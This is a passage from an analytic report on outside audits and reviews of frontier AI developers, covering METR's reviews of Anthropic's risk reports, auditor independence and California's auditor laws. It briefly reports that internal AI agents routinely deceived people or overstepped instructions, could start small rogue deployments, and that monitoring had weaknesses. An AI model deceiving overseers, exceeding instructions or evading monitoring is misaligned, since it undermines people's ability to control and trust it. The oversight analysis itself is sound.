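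Other industries have ways to limit the danger of sharing confidential material with reviewers. Reviewers can read documents in a supervised room or on a device that the company monitors, and the company can record which files they open. Companies negotiating a merger often use "clean teams", who may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, with only part of the audit team receiving the most sensitive information. The risk is that one auditor sees the test results, another sees the launch decision, and nobody notices that the decision ignored the results. One lead auditor should therefore be able to compare the two.

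Lawyers may add to the secrecy. If a review shows that executives knew of a danger and did nothing, an injured person could later use the review as evidence of negligence. This gives the company a reason to keep the findings short or unwritten.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This statement takes little effort and could prevent a company from publishing the favourable findings while withholding an unfavourable one.

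Anthropic's policy is stricter about redactions in an adequacy review than in a compliance review. Outside experts who assess a risk report are to comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable and whether the redacted material affects their disagreements with the company. The policy has no such rule for the yearly compliance review and doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing that review.

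The August 2026 risk report shows why somebody should check redactions. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and had it compare them with the draft report. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the draft was largely faithful, but that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and deserves credit for publishing them, but a model that the company trained, and whose safety the report covers, is no substitute for an outside reader with the same access.

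### Once a year is too seldom

Homewood and colleagues' two more ambitious designs both involve a review every 12 months. They argue that more frequent reviews might not be worth the extra cost and could wear staff out. But at the current pace, a company makes three major releases in that time. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than auditors' methods for evaluating them. Anthropic's filters were off for 11 months, so a yearly reviewer could have visited just before they went off and again just after they came back on.

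A fixed date also encourages what Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior", when staff follow the rules more closely because the reviewer is about to arrive. If reviews took place before each major launch, staff would be most careful when it mattered most. Companies are likely to resist this, because a late review could delay the launch.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits according to what is changing. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review launches and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. Internal auditors could do some of this work between outside visits. Gomez and colleagues list continuing oversight as one of the main benefits of an internal audit function.

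Each conclusion would also come with conditions, such as the model's version and safety settings, and would lapse if these changed significantly. For a review of independence, the conditions should include whom the head of safety reports to. OpenAI replaced its structure in July 2026, so an auditor who approved its arrangements in June would have been describing a structure that was gone a month later.

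## What have outside reviews of AI developers found so far?

Most detailed outside reviews published so far test whether a developer's argument about risk is sound, and very few test whether the company followed its own rules. METR's have been the most thorough. In three reviews of Anthropic, METR accepted the company's conclusion that a risk was very low but found gaps in the reasoning each time. In one, it also found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer in its own favour.

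### Three reviews of Anthropic's arguments

In August 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its pilot report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in the report that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team read the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

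METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. Anthropic had to state, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether it had withheld anything researchers would consider essential. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence that there were none.

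The checklist did lead to an important correction. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer need not have been a lie, since Anthropic hadn't looked closely enough until METR asked.

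METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it doubted that Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough. It also thought the company had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

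Some of Anthropic's private answers reassured METR, while others revealed new problems. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that rewarded bad behaviour, but the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which removed much of METR's concern. Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in one of its experiments. The model had probably performed worse than reported, which was good news in this case, but the problems made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

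In March 2026, METR began reviewing a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Its own testing of the model persuaded it, along with months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field.

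In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed partly because nothing had gone badly wrong since the launch. Nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had that evidence, so METR's agreement is a weaker endorsement than it first appears. A safety officer who objected before the release that the company's case was too weak would have been right about the case, even though the model turned out not to be dangerous in this way.

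### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

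At first, three of the sixteen had answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then counted all of them as having answered no. In its March review, METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured them but accepted that all five had changed their minds. By May, METR had learned from Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

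METR found the mistake only the second time it looked at the survey, and a reader of the public report could not have found it.

The other fifteen answers were less informative than Anthropic needed. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%, so even honest and perfectly accurate answers could not establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

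METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the threshold had been reached, and put the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". The company then followed up only with employees whose answers pointed to a higher risk, contrary to its own conclusion. METR had no reason to think that the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with everyone or with no one would have been fairer.

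METR also objected that Anthropic had argued only that the model could not fully automate research, a problem that a better survey would not have fixed. METR argued that AI progress could still speed up enormously, with many of the same dangers, if models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

### Four companies at once

In February 2026, METR also began a project in which it wrote its own assessment instead of commenting on a company's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read that model's raw chain of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed a four-week period rather than a product launch, so it could include unreleased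 models. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

The findings about the companies are fairly general. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were doing significant engineering work at these companies, and they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions when given hard tasks. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. In a separate exercise proposed by an Anthropic employee, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems and found weaknesses in its monitoring software. This was much closer to an audit than anything in METR's earlier reviews, because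 the researcher tested the controls instead of asking whether they existed.

METR avoided obvious comparisons between the four companies. It gave each a private report, which safety staff might be able to use to argue for better monitoring. But outside readers and regulators who have only the public version can't tell which company's monitoring was worst, only that quality varied.

### What the companies could block, and what they changed

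| METR's review | What the company could do before publication | What happened to the text | What changed in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text, on an informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | Anthropic made no changes | Anthropic revised its report, and the issues METR considered significant fell from six to three |
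| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training | Anthropic revised its report, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones |
| Automated R&D, May 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Anthropic redacted nothing | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
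| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own private information, or leave without anyone knowing; no right to approve the report | Companies removed some supporting detail | METR made minor edits after the companies saw a draft |

Anthropic never used its veto over publication. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been embarrassing. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can stop publication has a reason to phrase things gently. METR wants future companies to be able to redact secrets but not to block a review.

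The Frontier Risk Report came closer to this but has a different weakness. Any of the companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether another joined and left. METR also says that it pushed back only on redactions that mattered a lot, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its conclusions. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

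METR's reviewers also checked what Anthropic had removed from its public reports. Anthropic made five redactions in its Opus 4.6 sabotage report and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk. The one exception was a passage that it thought Anthropic could have released in part.

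For the two 2026 reviews, METR published one version on Anthropic's original text and another on the revised text. METR (2026) recommends that people read the original. Publishing both is good practice, because otherwise a company can fix its worst mistakes in private and then publish a favourable review of the corrected report. For the pilot, METR published only its view of the final version and a count of the issues that had disappeared.

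Most of the known changes were to Anthropic's documents rather than its practices. Anthropic (2025) says that after the pilot reviews it edited its report to clarify the situation "rather than introducing new safeguards". The report's core team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and it preferred to publish without waiting for a consensus. There was at least one sign of a practical effect, as Anthropic suggested steps to reduce the training pressure on future models' reasoning. METR also advised the company to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. This would cost far more than editing a report, and reviewers can recommend such a change but cannot require it.

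### Anthropic's own rules for outside review

Anthropic added outside review to its policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR had less freedom when it reviewed automated R&D, because Anthropic kept a veto over the review. That review started ten days after the policy took effect, but the new terms may not have applied to it, because Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 was capable enough to make outside review compulsory.

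Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report on a "highly capable" model is "significantly redacted". Its chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, but Anthropic has changed the definition of a highly capable model.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles relative to both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

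Under the second test, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools doubled the speed of research but progress stayed level because other sources of improvement were declining. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which is a defensible aim for a risk threshold. It is less sensible as a trigger for outside review, since a company whose research depends that heavily on AI would already benefit from someone checking its work.

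The rules for choosing reviewers have become stricter. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Their revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the board and the Trust about its choice, but Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval. Version 3.4 also makes clear that Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, as long as every part has at least one reviewer. This lets a biologist review the biology, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument.

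The timing of a review limits how much it can help safety staff. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and by then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would help directors, but employees who object before the executives decide would still have no outside support. Thirty days may also be too short. METR took more than seven weeks to finish its review of automated R&D, and its conclusions did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

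#### The August report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust did not use its power to request an outside review for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and thought it should at least do so next time. The Next Web put outside review first among the things that would settle the report's open questions. It also noted that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

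There was a good case for using the power. The August report runs to 186 pages, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, because its best tests no longer registered improvements. METR had found the evidence on this subject inadequate three months earlier. The August report also disclosed that the filters on the contractor platforms had been off for 11 months, a failure an outsider might have wanted to examine.

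### Has anyone checked Anthropic's compliance?

METR's reviews tested arguments, not whether Anthropic complied with its policy. Anthropic promises a yearly compliance review, in the same words, in versions 3.0 and 3.4 of the policy, but its public log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, records no such review. Anthropic could have commissioned one without publishing it, but there is currently no public outside finding on whether the company kept to its policy.

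The best published evidence on compliance is still Anthropic's own, from October 2024. Besides the late tests and other lapses already described, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin its policy called for. The margin was supposed to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale made a model dangerous. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because they did not know how to make precise ones.

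Anthropic changed or clarified the policy in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it started tracking the gaps in its testing. It drew two lessons, one of which was that its policies needed more flexibility. An outsider might have asked whether the company should instead have kept the rule and hired more testers.

METR briefly addressed compliance in its pilot review by asking whether any employee had reported a problem with the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. METR recorded that answer, whereas an auditor would have asked to see the reporting system.

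### The other developers

Outsiders know less about compliance at most other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest recent comparison. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The overall scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance | What the panel or the institute noted about checks and authority |
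|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B | Promises outside compliance reviews, but has "no independent audit" of its safety tests |
| OpenAI | C or C+ (2.28) | C+ | C | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | No internal or external audit mechanism; unclear who can halt a launch apart from executives |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Needs a way to audit its framework; board has no stated power over deployment |
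| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body |

The institute lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another, so the numerical score is a better guide. G42 is not among the nine companies.

All five companies in the table have since promised the White House that they will hire an outside auditor by the end of December, so some of these remarks may soon be out of date. As of June, the panel knew of no audit at Google DeepMind, and xAI had not specified who makes the decisions that an auditor would check.

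OpenAI does better on outside testing, and the panel credited it with working with a range of testers. METR evaluated both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR used a similar assurance checklist for GPT-5. Readers can learn about the models from these evaluations, but not much about whether OpenAI follows its framework. Future of Life Institute also notes that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use. The outside testers finished only after employees had been using the model widely for some time. OpenAI lost credit for this, although companies that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse.

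### Judging from outside

As that example suggests, public raters can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this, and also that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It sent the nine companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, and five replied. xAI did not, though it had always taken part before.

The grades also depend on judgments that other experts might not share. Each panel member decided how to weight the indicators. One indicator is whether a company supports prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a policy position rather than a safety practice. One panel member's remark that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint" seems harsh, given that METR had published three reviews of the company's risk arguments by then.

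SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks, updated its ratings in July 2026. It also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Future of Life Institute's framework grades, although the institute's panel did the scoring. If the two organisations agree about a company, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had gathered evidence separately. Both mainly judge whether a framework is adequate as written.

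On whistleblowing, the Future of Life Institute also compared companies' policies with their conduct. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The panel found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta was the clearest case because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. These findings are more relevant to the independence of safety staff than the overall grades are, because a tester deciding whether to object to a launch will probably pay more attention to what happened to the last person who objected than to the written policy.

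The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tested adherence more directly. In 2026 it complained that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this. Anyone can make such a complaint by comparing a company's framework with what it publishes about a model, and since January a well-founded complaint has been able to lead to a fine in California. But a watchdog can catch only departures that show up in public documents, and can't demand the launch records that might settle a dispute about what the company did. METR had at least some of that kind of access at Anthropic, but Anthropic had asked it a different question.

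## Who is fit to be the auditor, and who pays?

METR's reviewers specialise in assessing what models can do, which is a different job from checking whether a company follows its own rules. Several kinds of organisation could do that checking, but each lacks something the job needs. Most would also depend on the company for the contract, the fee and the documents, and this dependence may matter more than their expertise.

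### The candidates

The table gives a rough comparison. Individual firms vary a lot.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Audit experience | Security clearance | Capacity | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Little on AI models, but they can hire specialists | The most: testing controls, sampling, signing opinions | Some staff, through government work | Large | May also want to sell the company tax or consulting services |
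| Specialist nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research | The most on dangerous abilities and risk arguments | Little in compliance work | Less common | Small | Need the company's cooperation, even if donors pay |
| Law firms | Little | Internal investigations and interviews, but few routine audits | Some lawyers | Large | Owe loyalty to the client who pays |
| Security firms | Strong on networks and software, weaker on biology | Long experience of certificates and simulated attacks | Common among government contractors | Medium to large | May also sell the repairs they recommend |
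| Government institutes | Varies by country | Mostly tests of models | The best placed | Usually small | Need no fee, but may need the company's consent |

To judge whether safety staff are independent, an auditor needs the skills of an accountant or a lawyer, because the work involves finding out who asked for a delay, who refused it and what happened to the person who asked. But a team without technical skill could miss subtler problems. If the research side gave testers a tenth of the computing time they wanted, only somebody who runs such tests could tell whether the results were still useful. Security clearance matters mainly for biological and nuclear risks, where some of the relevant knowledge is classified. An auditor reading the minutes of a launch meeting probably doesn't need it.

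Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some necessary expertise should use subcontractors or form consortia. An accounting firm could lead the audit and sign the report while METR or a similar group examined the tests. This is probably the most realistic arrangement for Illinois's first audits, although somebody would have to check each subcontractor's ties to the developer too.

### A profession that does not exist yet

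Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law "describes a profession that does not exist". The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations made a similar complaint, calling the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one of the state's audit bills. They argued that AI auditors had no standard procedures, no proper rules of professional conduct and too few resources for such complex work.

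That description was fair, but the groups gave it in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors and hold them to rules of conduct. The bill would provide some of what the groups said was missing.

The usual reply is that demand will create the profession, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy, and that Illinois has allowed time for this by delaying its audits until 2028. Anthropic made a related argument about outside testing in 2024, writing that the way to find the right standards was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it".

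The profession doesn't need to be large, either. The EU Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to at most 15 companies. If each company needed ten auditors for three months a year, that would be full-time work for about 38 people. Finding them may still be difficult, because anyone who can judge a frontier developer's tests could probably earn more working for a developer.

Demand for audits is more likely to produce auditors than to produce auditing standards. If nobody defines a good audit, audit firms can compete on price and on how little they disturb the client. The delay to 2028 will therefore help much more if somebody uses it to write down what an auditor must check.

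### How a company can influence its auditor

A company can get a lenient report without bribing its auditor. Because it chooses the auditor, it can ask several firms how they would interpret an awkward rule and hire the one with the loosest interpretation. It often decides which documents and employees the auditor sees, and an auditor who demands too much may get less help next time. An auditor can face this pressure even without a fee, as METR's restraint over redactions showed.

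The prospect of repeat business may be the biggest problem. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and normally has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. The number of further audits it can expect is:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

Now suppose that a critical report would cut the auditor's chance of keeping the contract next year to 60%, after which the chance would return to 90%. The auditor could then expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6 further audits instead of 9. It would lose $3 million in expected fees, three times what it earned for writing the report. These numbers are invented, but the auditor would expect to lose income whenever criticism makes the company less likely to rehire it.

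Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent this, because the loss comes from future contracts.

Auditors may also hope to work for the company one day. A frontier developer can offer a young auditor a much higher salary and shares that may rise sharply in value, and the auditor knows that the company will read the report.

### What could loosen the company's hold

One remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor. The company could then no longer look for a lenient one, and an auditor who wrote a critical report would lose future work only if the regulator also disliked the report. Neither Illinois's law nor the FRONTIER Act provides for this. The regulator would have to know which auditors are good, and few regulators do yet.

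Under a pooled fee system, each developer would pay into a fund and the fund's manager would pay the auditors, so no auditor would be paid directly by the developer it audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that in June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators remain "financially independent of any given developer". With pooled funding, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, and companies could lobby together for a smaller fund. An auditor on a flat fee also earns as much for five interviews as for 25, so somebody has to check the work, as researchers did in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

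Paying auditors from a pooled fund does little to make them independent if the company being audited still chooses its auditor, because an auditor that loses the contract still loses the income.

Rotation limits how much future business an auditor can lose. If the auditor in the example could do at most three more audits for the company, it would expect about 2.4 of them after a mild report and 1.6 after a critical one. Criticism would then cost the auditor about $0.8 million instead of $3 million. A single fixed term that the company could neither cancel nor renew would reduce that cost to zero. But a new auditor needs time to learn how a complicated company works, and if only three or four firms are qualified, they will soon have audited every client.

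Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, so that auditors don't review people they recently worked with or a company they are about to join. However, many of the people who understand how a frontier model is trained learned it at a frontier developer, so a long wait would exclude some of the best candidates. Barring former employees only from auditing their old employer would exclude fewer people than barring them from all audit work.

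They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

#### Who inspects the inspectors?

An accreditation scheme could keep out unqualified firms. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties. A firm might then be certified to examine how a company makes launch decisions but not how it tests for biological risk.

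Accreditation shows that a firm can do good work, but not that it did so on a particular job. One recommendation is to have audits checked by a new body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US nonprofit that inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors might reopen the file on a favourable audit and ask why the auditor had interviewed the head of research but nobody who had tested the model. With perhaps 15 audits a year, the inspectors could reopen every file.

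Inspections would give auditors something to fear besides losing a client. They would work less well if the inspectors came from the same few organisations as the auditors, which is likely in such a small field. Some of the proposal's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business from wider auditing but would also have to submit to the inspections.

### California's two laws

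Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. Neither bill assigns auditors to companies or pools the auditors' fees.

SB 813 became much weaker on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that in an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given companies equally strong reasons to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators replaced this plan with a seven-member state commission that would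 write safety standards. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, and legislators dropped the commission too.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing organisations that fall short. The working groups that help it identify standards must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but their employers may later have to meet the standards.

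The law's definition of independence repeats most of the EU Code's wording for outside evaluators but leaves out the ban on financial dependence. A verifier may accept payment at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result, but must ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgment. An organisation that earned 80% of its income from one developer might therefore still qualify.

The bigger limitation is that nobody has to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework", and the law's text expressly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A company that wants a designated verifier must also find one willing to take the job. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant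 evidence but doesn't settle the case.

AB 1405 has more force over auditors. The state must set up its register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework would probably count, because California law requires the developer to follow it.

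CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the rules for registered auditors. They must turn down an audit if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not stop an employee from blowing the whistle or punish one who does. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

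An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later, although discussing the job during the audit would break the rule.

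Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The exemption avoids duplicating accountants' existing professional rules on independence, but it may give accounting firms an advantage over specialist nonprofits, which have to comply with the whole law.

OpenAI supported both bills, Xinhua reports, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. California's criteria for verifiers are also not due until the day Illinois's audit duty begins, and California's register may open a year later, so the first companies to hire an auditor for Illinois will have little help from either in choosing one.

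### Government reviewers have bosses too

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fee, but someone still sets its budget and can dismiss its head. The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently.

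CAISSI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story that relies on two anonymous former government officials. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI about six months before.

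The questions that test whether a company's safety staff are independent work just as well for an auditor, and CAISSI does badly on most of them. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the current acting director also runs its parent institute. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August.

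There is a reasonable case for the new reporting line. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. ABC News reports that some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI's testing may also achieve more if the president's advisers listen to the centre.

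Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Neither news report shows that anyone has done so or establishes why publication stopped. But the White House promises "continued U.S. leadership" in AI, so the people who receive an unwelcome test result may have a reason to want American models released quickly. A company creates a similar conflict when it puts its safety team under the head of research. If CAISSI had to publish its findings and its director had a fixed term, outsiders could at least see a bad result before anyone could suppress it.

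The reporting line would matter even more if the government began to license private auditors. Under the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal centre with CAISSI's old name would have licensed verifiers, written their conflict-of-interest rules and disciplined those that broke them. A developer that disliked a strict verifier could have complained to the White House, whose officials might have had influence over the verifier's licence.

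## What happened in other industries that required separation and outside checks?

Other industries have tried many of the remedies now proposed for AI developers, and some have produced enough data to judge the results. The most convincing success came from changing who chose and paid outside auditors and who rechecked their work. Laws that made companies create a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer achieved much less, at least where they required little beyond the committee or officer.

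The evidence varies a lot in quality.

| Case | Part of independence that changed | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Who chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor | Strong: a randomised experiment |
| Risk management at US banks | The status of risk officers and board risk committees | Mixed: a correlation, then a test of a legal change |
| Audits of US-listed companies | Outside inspection of the auditors | Moderate: comparisons between audit firms over time |
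| Boeing's delegated safety staff | Reporting lines and protection from pressure | Weak on cause, but detailed on what staff experienced |
| Facebook's privacy programme | Who can dismiss compliance officers; an outside assessor | Weak: one company, and allegations that it disputes |
| Large online platforms in the EU | A separate compliance function and a yearly audit | Weak: no comparison group |

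### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards that would be familiar to anyone drafting an AI audit law. Auditors needed a certificate and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

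These safeguards failed. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places shortly afterward. For suspended particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the researchers' estimate of what a proper one would cost, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

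The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning.
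- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The package reduced false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

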